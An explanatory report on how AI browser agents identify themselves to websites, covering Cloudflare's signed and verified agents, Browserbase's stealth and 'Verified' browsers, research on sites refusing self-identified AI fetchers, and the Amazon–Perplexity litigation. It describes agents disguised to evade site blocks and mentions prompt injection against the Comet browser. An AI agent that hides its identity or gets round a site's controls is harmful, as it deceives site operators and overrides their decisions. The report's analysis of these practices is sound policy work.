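Cloudflare checks signatures for the sites it protects. In August 2025 it created a category called signed agents, for agents that take instructions from many end users instead of one company. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first members as ChatGPT agent, the open-source agent Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser also sell stealth features.

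On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged this category into its list of Verified bots. To join the list, a bot must identify itself reliably and must not abuse its access. *Verified bots* says this includes obeying robots.txt and not evading site owners' preferences. Cloudflare lists both Browserbase and Kernel as intermediaries, and warns that a site may trust the operator of such a service without trusting everyone who uses it.

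Bots on the list used to be admitted by default. Now they are only eligible, and a site's settings for each type of bot decide whether they get in. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker announced that from 15 September 2026, new sites on Cloudflare would block agents by default on pages that display ads. They reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Site owners can change the setting, but until they do, even a Verified agent that identifies itself is blocked from those pages.

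### Browserbase's "Verified" browser

Browserbase also uses the word "Verified" for a different product, a version of Chromium with what the company calls real fingerprints, which its anti-bot partners recognise. Web Bot Auth is a separate feature, still in beta. The two are easy to confuse because Cloudflare's directory lists the company's signed traffic as "Browserbase Verified" (Cloudflare Radar, *Bot Information for Browserbase Verified*).

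| | What the browser presents | Who can recognise it as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth mode | Traits meant to look like an ordinary person's browser | Nobody, if the disguise works |
| Browserbase Verified | A consistent fingerprint known to certain anti-bot services | Browserbase's partners |
| Web Bot Auth | A signature that names the operator | Any site that checks signatures |

Browserbase's *Agent Auth & Identity*, an earlier version of its documentation, contrasts Verified with "trying to evade detection". The contrast holds for a partner that knows what it is admitting, but it is weaker for a site whose anti-bot service has no agreement with Browserbase. Verified sessions use Windows by default, while the company's other sessions use Linux, and on such a site a Verified session may look like a shopper on a Windows computer.

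Browserbase's *What is a browser fingerprint?* describes Verified as giving the agent a steady, recognisable identity instead of hiding it. But that identity belongs to the browser, not to the customer or the user. Browserbase doesn't publish how its partners recognise it, so outsiders can't check this private arrangement as they could check a Web Bot Auth signature with the public key.

Verified also leaves some doubt about who has agreed to the visit. Suppose the kettle shop's terms ban agents, but its anti-bot service recognises the Verified browser and lets it in. The vendor can argue that the shop's own service allowed the visit. The shop can answer that it hired the service to enforce its wishes and was never told about the exception. The argument would be easier to settle if the service showed the shop which vendors it admits and let the shop refuse them.

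### Proof that a person stands behind the agent

Some websites may care more about whether a real person sent an agent than about which company runs it. Browserbase offers one way to prove this through AgentKit, made by the identity company Tools for Humanity. A person registers a digital wallet once and links it to a verified human identity. The agent can then sign a proof that it acts for a real person, without revealing who.

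For now the proof mainly serves Browserbase. Customers who pay per session through the x402 payment protocol, instead of opening an account, can use it to get access to the Verified browser. Agents without the proof still get an ordinary browser. Browserbase's documentation doesn't say that the kettle shop receives the proof. Even if the shop did receive it, the shop would learn only that someone had registered, not that this person owned the account or had asked for a kettle. The proof also wouldn't limit how many agents a person could run, since one registration works for many sessions.

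Cloudflare is working on a way to distinguish between users of the same agent. Sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent, according to *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). (A hash is a code computed from other data, here a user's identity, that doesn't directly reveal the data.) If one customer of a shopping assistant keeps using stolen cards, the shop could block that customer and keep serving the rest.

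But such a code also lets a site follow a person's visits, at least until the code changes. Meunier and Major rule out signing keys tied to an individual to prevent tracking. Lee and Becker concede that a system built on forwarded identities may reach only "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) suggests checking the person's permission separately from the operator's signature. The permission would state what the agent may do, how much it may spend and until when. For the kettle buyer, it might cover one kettle for up to $40, today only. The shop would check the signature, then the permission, then its own limits, and send the buyer a receipt. This comes closer than the other schemes to what the shop needs to know, because it concerns the purchase itself, but it doesn't help with an agent that works inside the customer's own browser and doesn't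 identify itself. For that case, Loosemore recommends limiting the action, such as with a spending cap or a fresh confirmation from the customer, which works whether or not the shop can tell that software is clicking.

### Telling agents the rules

Identification is more useful if sites can also tell an agent what they allow. Site owners have no standard way to use a robots.txt file to let an assistant buy one kettle but not copy the catalogue.

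*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new file, agents.txt, in which a site could set different rules for different purposes. Each agent would declare who it is, whom it represents and what it intends to do. The site could then limit how fast agents make requests instead of blocking them all. The proposal assumes that an agent should have the same access as the person it acts for, which many site owners would dispute. It also depends on honest declarations, since a price scraper could describe itself as a shopper.

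There are already competing proposals for this role. *A Scanner Named ARWP* (hrbrmstr, 2026) traces an unfamiliar visitor in a website's logs to Agent-Ready Web Profile, a project that proposes another file. The visitor was a scanner that checked robots.txt first and then looked for the new file, which the site didn't have. Cloudflare is testing an addition to robots.txt that states what a visitor may keep. Its strictest setting lets an agent interact with a page but not store or reuse anything, which would suit an agent ordering a kettle. A developer who wants to follow a site's rules may have to look for them in several places.

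### Does honesty pay?

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block, which gives its developer a reason to hide it. Perplexity refused to identify its Assistant in a way that would have let Amazon block it, which is consistent with this incentive.

Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, tested how the 10,000 most popular websites treat visitors that identify themselves as AI agents. They requested each page with software that imitated Chrome's connection, and changed only the user-agent string. When the string named ChatGPT's page fetcher, 21% of sites refused the request and another 5% sent a different page. Between 18% and 28% of sites refused each of the other AI names, while 5.7% refused an invented bot name and 0.5% refused a visitor claiming to be Firefox.

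Chen and colleagues found that 88% of the refusals of AI page fetchers did not appear in the site's robots.txt file. A developer who read and followed the file would often be blocked anyway.

An agent can retrieve more pages if it can prove its identity. The researchers used Anthropic's real fetcher, whose requests come from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to request a sample of pages. It retrieved 77% of the pages that had been denied to the researchers' imitation of it. Many sites, or the services that protect them, therefore seem to be blocking possible impostors rather than the agent itself.

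Proof of identity doesn't remove the whole penalty, though. If the same share held for all the sites that refused the ChatGPT name, about 5% of sites would still refuse a proven agent, roughly ten times the rate for Firefox. This estimate is rough because it combines results for two companies' fetchers. The study also measured only page reading and left out login and cart pages, where a shop may be stricter.

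A vendor's choice depends on how many sites admit agents that identify themselves. Suppose a disguised browser gets into 80 of 100 protected shops. If 50 shops admit identified agents, a vendor that always signs its agents' requests reaches 30 fewer shops, and its customers may move to a rival that disguises its agents. If 90 admit them, the vendor reaches ten more shops by signing and can save the cost of the disguise.

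A vendor that cares only about access would do even better by signing where agents are welcome and hiding everywhere else. Browserbase already sells signatures for the first approach, and residential proxies and CAPTCHA solving for the second. This would be bad for the kettle shop, because if it refuses signed agents, they may come back unsigned, and Web Bot Auth cannot detect unsigned agents.

Cloudflare tries to deter evasion by threatening to withdraw a vendor's trusted status. More than 20% of web domains use its network, so a vendor caught hiding from one site could lose its standing on all of them. Lee and Becker call this loss of status "a deterrent with teeth". The threat works only if Cloudflare can trace unsigned traffic to the vendor. This may often be possible, because researchers have found that most cloud browsers have recognisable fingerprints, but the vendors that disguise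 their traffic best are the least likely to be caught.

The kettle shop, too, can give the start-up a reason to sign its agent, at least on the shop's own site, by letting signed agents buy kettles and challenging unsigned ones. If the shop instead blocks every agent that identifies itself, it encourages the start-up to hide its agent better.

### Who would keep the list?

A system of trusted identities needs somebody to decide whom to trust. In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepts that signatures solve a real problem but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company both decide which agents to trust and control their access. Nemethi asks whether this version is "a product moat wrapped in a standard".

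Cloudflare has several interests at once. It blocks bots, rents out a cloud browser, and keeps the directory of trusted bots, which includes its own browser, as Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for Cloudflare Browser Run Verified* shows. A competing vendor must apply to Cloudflare for the same status. If Cloudflare refuses, the vendor's dashboard doesn't show why, and the vendor has to ask the support team. This power is real, since Chen and colleagues found that a few intermediaries set most of the refusals they measured.

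Defenders can point out that the protocol is open. An operator publishes its key on its own website, and any shop can check the signature without Cloudflare. In October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*, Cloudflare also proposed a common format for lists of agents' keys, which would let other organisations keep lists too. There is also some evidence against favouritism. Lee writes that Cloudflare's own browser always gets a bot score of 1, which marks it as automated, so customers can block it like any other.

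With an open system, anyone can check an agent's signature, but a shop still has to decide which operators to trust. The owner of a small kettle shop won't investigate thousands of them, and will probably accept whatever list and default settings come with the anti-bot service. Meunier and Major themselves identify control over a public list as a problem. The IETF group is required by its charter to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", but it is writing rules for signatures, not for the companies that sell lists.

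A different design might need less trust in a central list. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system in which a site could recognise wanted traffic and limit its rate without linking a request to a particular sender. That would protect small operators and users who don't want companies to track them. But unlike an ordinary signature, it wouldn't give the kettle shop the name of a company to write to when an agent breaks the shop's terms.

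## Should a website be able to refuse a user's agent?

A site has good reason to refuse an agent that overloads its servers, copies its articles for resale or grabs scarce tickets, but much less reason to refuse an order for a kettle just because software placed it. The groups that filed briefs in Amazon's case against Perplexity disagree about who should choose a customer's software, but even the publishers who backed Amazon accept that reading public pages doesn't violate the CFAA. The publishers mainly want the power to keep an agent out of password-protected pages after telling its maker to stop.

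### The sites' case

Amazon argues that a company that makes purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It says food-delivery apps and travel agencies work this way. Travel agencies don't always do so, and airlines have sued them over it. The comparison with delivery apps is better. Some apps used to list restaurants without asking, but since 2021 California has required them to get the restaurant's agreement first.

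But a delivery app takes the customer's order itself, whereas a Comet user orders from Amazon through their own account. The comparison better fits an earlier Perplexity feature, "Buy with Pro". It let subscribers buy from Amazon through Prime accounts that Perplexity managed, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026). Amazon objected to that feature in November 2024, before Comet existed.

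Amazon also says disguised agents expose its customers to cyberattacks, Press Gazette reports. In October 2025, researchers at the browser maker Brave reported that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an AI model mistakes text on a web page for instructions from its user. A customer whose agent is tricked this way may well ask the shop for a refund. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, but the general risk is real, and the shop can't reduce it by improving its own security.

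#### Publishers have more at stake

A shop earns money when an agent buys a kettle, but a publisher's advertisers pay for people to see their ads, so an agent's visit may be worth nothing to those advertisers. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, told the appeals court that its members need to distinguish people from bots to sell advertising and subscriptions. Its members also earn commissions when readers follow a link and buy something.

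PPC Land summarises figures from a second trade body, Digital Content Next. One industry study estimated that 8.5% of ad traffic is invalid, meaning mostly bots, and that the annual loss is $63 billion. Another measure, "general invalid traffic", rose 86% in a year. The online magazine Salon lost an advertiser that was worried about bots.

These figures show that bots are expensive for advertisers, but they provide little evidence about agents that work for a particular user. The 86% rise was in the second half of 2024, before Comet came out. It also reflects mainly bots that routine checks can recognise, so a well-disguised agent would not be counted.

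Digital Content Next also fears that an agent could use one subscriber's login to collect everything behind a paywall, which the agent's maker could then repackage for other readers. That would threaten subscriptions and licensing deals, such as one between News Corp and Meta reportedly worth up to $50 million a year. However, the harm in this example comes from the copying and resale, whereas a subscriber who asks for a summary of one article has already paid to read it.

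Publishers could allow the summary and sue over the resale, but they may never find out that the resale happened. Comet sends snapshots of pages to Perplexity's servers, and a publisher can't see what happens to them there. For a small newspaper, blocking the agent is much cheaper than proving in court what its maker did with an article.

#### Who answers to the site?

MLex's *Perplexity not authorized to access Amazon, software group tells US court* (2026) reports that the Software & Information Industry Association warned that a win for Perplexity would let companies use their agents on any site's password-protected pages without being accountable to the site. After Perplexity won, the association told the court that the decision had created "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for its agent's actions, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case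 against Perplexity AI* (2026).

If a site has a claim only against the user, the company that could fix a problem has little legal reason to do so. This may be the sites' best argument, because it holds even if agents do no more damage than people.

### The case for users' tools

EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the browser maker Mozilla and three other organisations joined, warns against giving companies "veto power" over how people use public information on their sites. Friendly Social Browser changes how its users see Facebook, and in 2020 Facebook threatened its developers with liability under anti-hacking laws. EFF argues that the same legal theory would let sites forbid password managers and screen readers.

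Amazon hasn't tried to ban screen readers, and disability law might stop a shop that did. But under the rule Amazon wanted, a shop could block a password manager the same way it could block Comet, just by writing to the product's maker and withdrawing permission.

EFF also argues that sites use the CFAA to block competition. It cites an estimate that airlines' resistance to fare-comparison services costs travellers $7.3 billion a year. This is a better argument for comparison tools than for agents that log in, since most fares and prices are on public pages. A kettle buyer can use a tool to compare prices on those pages and then place the order by hand.

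Some research needs pages that only the account holder can see, so the publishers' concession about public pages doesn't protect it. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), written with the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the Citizen Browser Project, in which volunteers used a special browser to share what Facebook and YouTube showed them. Researchers at New York University gave Facebook users a browser extension for sharing the political ads they saw, and Facebook threatened legal action.

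The ACLU also cites a survey of 167 researchers that found more than 100 studies of X had been cancelled, delayed or redirected. More than half of the respondents feared that X would sue them. Legal threats can therefore stop research even if the company would lose in court.

The News/Media Alliance agrees that companies and officials have sometimes misused computer-crime laws against journalists, but says this case is different because Perplexity entered protected pages for commercial purposes after a clear refusal. But the CFAA's ban on unauthorised access has no exception for research, so if a letter could make Perplexity's access illegal, a similar letter could make a university's access illegal too. The Knight Institute has proposed that Congress protect privacy-preserving research in the public interest. That would help researchers, but not someone using an agent to buy a kettle.

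### Does a right to enter include the choice of software?

The News/Media Alliance says that customers can't pass their access on to a bot if the site forbids it. On this view, a user may send an agent only if the site and the agent's maker have reached an agreement. The ACLU replies that a tool acting with the user's consent "stands in the user's shoes".

Everyday comparisons support both sides. A shop may turn away a professional shopper, since the law generally lets a business choose its customers as long as it doesn't discriminate. But a shop that accepts orders by phone doesn't normally get to choose which phone the customer uses. An agent resembles both the phone and the shopper, because it carries the user's order but may also choose the product.

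It is more useful to ask what an agent does to a site that a person wouldn't. An agent can open a thousand pages in an hour, keep a copy of each one and order within a second of a sale opening. A shop could set the same limits on speed and quantity for everyone, such as two kettles per order, without knowing what software each customer uses.

Such limits don't help when even one ordinary visit causes a loss, as when an agent reads a publisher's page and nobody sees the ads. The publisher has to refuse agents or charge for their visits, so it has a stronger case for refusing them than the kettle shop, which gets paid whether a person or an agent buys the kettle.

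Amazon is in between, because it sells both products and advertising. Perplexity accused it of wanting to "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon can fairly say that advertising helps pay for the store, but its customers never promised to look at the ads, and many already ignore them. The loss of advertising revenue to agents may also be limited for now. In survey figures reported in EMARKETER's *Perplexity appeals Amazon ban on its shopping agent*, 64% of consumers use AI to compare products, but only 22% use it to fill a basket and check out.

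### Does it matter that Amazon has its own agents?

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, had more than 300 million users in 2025 and can buy products automatically, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. EFF notes that Rufus covers only products sold on Amazon, while an outside agent can compare several shops. Amazon therefore has a commercial reason to keep outside agents away, apart from any security concerns.

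Amazon also sends an agent to other companies' sites through its "Buy for Me" feature, which places orders with outside retailers for Amazon's customers. PPC Land reports that the feature grew from 65,000 products to over half a million, often listed without the retailers' knowledge or permission. In its appeal, Perplexity said Amazon had even listed Perplexity's merchandise.

This looks hypocritical, but Digital Content Next says that Buy for Me identifies itself, doesn't use customers' logins at other shops and follows sites' instructions to crawlers. If so, it does roughly what Amazon's terms require of visiting agents. It is less consistent with Amazon's public statement, because a retailer can't decide whether to take part in Buy for Me if it doesn't know that Amazon has listed its products.

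Wu uses Buy for Me to argue that sites can't keep a veto over agents once every major platform both receives agents and sends them out. But the veto could last if the large platforms made deals with one another. Amazon could admit another company's agent in return for access to that company's customers. The start-up with the kettle assistant has nothing similar to offer, so the veto would then mainly keep out newcomers.

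Some companies already prefer agreements to lawsuits. Wu mentions Shopify's system that lets agents find products and check out, and a shared standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe that lets merchants sell through agents. These arrangements suit shops that want agents' business, but they don't settle what happens when a shop refuses a customer's agent.

#### Market power

If the kettle shop refuses agents, the buyer can go to another shop. A refusal by Amazon affects competition in a way that a small shop's doesn't, because every outside shopping agent becomes much less useful for comparing prices when it loses access to the world's largest seller.

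This difference mostly doesn't matter under US law. Antitrust law generally lets even a dominant company choose whom it deals with, with narrow exceptions, and the CFAA gives a small shop the same protection as Amazon. The Ninth Circuit warned in *hiQ* that control over data could create "information monopolies". In the Perplexity case, MediaPost reports, it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", but the court didn't make Amazon's right to refuse depend on its size.

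The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes extra duties on very large platforms, including Amazon's marketplace. Lawmakers could add a duty to admit users' agents on fair terms. That would leave small shops free to refuse agents, but it wouldn't protect a patient whose only hospital bans agents from its portal, even though that patient can't go elsewhere.

Perplexity also has a commercial interest in shoppers. Its chief executive said in 2025 that its browser would track what people do online to build "hyper personalized" ad profiles, according to PPC Land. Shoppers who use Perplexity to avoid Amazon's ads may therefore see Perplexity's ads instead.

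### Does disguise wrong the site?

The News/Media Alliance calls misrepresentation "gate-evading" and compares it to hacking. It wants courts to treat a bot's access as unauthorised if the site expressly requires bots to identify themselves and the bot does not. Wu considers disguise harmless if the agent is still doing the user's task.

Both views should distinguish more between kinds of disguise. Chrome's user-agent string names Mozilla and Safari for historical reasons, so a site's operator can hardly treat every inaccurate string as a lie. Sending the standard string without mentioning the browser's assistant withholds information, but falsely answering a direct question about whether software is in control is a lie. A maker that releases an update to get past a block on its own product goes further still, because it knows the site's operator objects and deliberately overrides that objection.

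Disguise can do harm even when the agent has a right to enter. It stops a site from choosing a milder response, such as a separate checkout for agents, and it leads a publisher to charge advertisers for readers who weren't there. It also harms other customers, because sites have to make their checks stricter as disguises improve, so more people face CAPTCHAs or get blocked by mistake. Digital Content Next warned the court of this kind of arms race.

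The best defence of disguise is that sites often block undisguised agents, as the tests of popular websites showed. A patient who needs a hospital record may have no other way to get it through an agent. This can excuse disguise in a particular case, but it is a weak defence for a vendor that disguises every session, including on sites that would have admitted the agent.

### Possible rules

| Rule | Who gains most | Who bears the cost | What happens to the kettle order |
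|---|---|---|---|
| Sites have a veto | Large sites, and companies they make deals with | Users, start-ups and researchers | The shop decides |
| Agents inherit the user's rights | Users and agents' makers | Sites, especially those funded by advertising | It goes through |
| Agents must disclose automation | Sites and advertisers | Users whose agents get blocked for being honest | The shop decides, unless another rule limits refusals |
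| Vendors must know their customers | Sites facing fraud and mass abuse | Vendors and their honest customers | It goes through, and the vendor knows the start-up |
| Scarce goods have their own rules | Ordinary buyers | Touts, and some fans who use agents | Nothing changes |

#### A veto or inherited rights

A veto is simple, and it protects sites that can't afford to monitor every visitor. But if the assistant compares kettles at 500 shops, the start-up has to respect 500 separate decisions, and any shop that doesn't want to be compared can drop out. How harsh the rule is also depends on the penalty. A shop that can close an account or block an agent already has a limited veto. If the CFAA also applies, a customer's choice of software becomes a possible crime, which is hard to justify when the customer is only shopping for a kettle.

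Inherited rights would protect that choice, but sites would have to find out for themselves when a maker had used a visit for its own purposes. The rule would be fairer if makers had to keep records of what their agents did and show them to a court in a dispute.

#### Disclosure

Existing disclosure laws mostly protect people rather than websites. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A shop's checkout isn't a person, so a law for browser agents would need different wording.

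Signatures such as Web Bot Auth could make disclosure reliable, but requiring agents to disclose themselves gives sites a veto over them if sites can block every agent that complies. Lawmakers could avoid this by also limiting when sites may refuse agents.

EU banking rules already do something similar. Since 2018, customers have been able to give licensed companies access to their online payment accounts, and the bank can't require a contract with the company first. The company must identify itself to the bank, which can refuse access if it has evidence of fraud or unauthorised use. A similar rule for shopping would let the kettle shop reject an agent that uses stolen cards but not one that merely skips its ads.

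However, the system depends on regulators to license the companies. The cost of licensing makes sense for access to bank accounts, but it may be too high for a start-up whose agent orders kettles. Lawmakers could begin with services that people can't easily replace, such as hospital and insurance portals.

#### Knowing the customer

Banks must check who their customers are, and the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that cloud-computing companies verify their foreign customers. Requiring browser vendors to verify their customers would help most against mass account creation, because a site could trace the abuse to a real company.

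Requiring identification would do little about the kettle order, since the start-up is a real company and its identity was never the problem. Checks would also fall hardest on small customers. If a check cost $20, it would use up the first month's revenue from a customer on Browserbase's $20 plan. If vendors had to identify every user as well as every customer, they would hold records linking named people to the pharmacies, clinics and newspapers their agents visited. A milder version would require identification only from customers who want stealth features or open many accounts.

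#### Tickets and other scarce goods

A fast agent that buys a scarce ticket takes it from another fan, so sellers have a good reason to refuse even an honest, well-behaved agent during a sale. The BOTS Act already protects their purchase limits and queues.

Ticket touts still have a reason to evade a ban on software. In November 2025 the UK government announced plans to ban the resale of tickets above their original price, which would remove most of the profit from touting, with or without software. Fans with fast agents could still get ahead of fans without them. A seller could prevent that by drawing lots among registered accounts instead of serving whoever clicks first.
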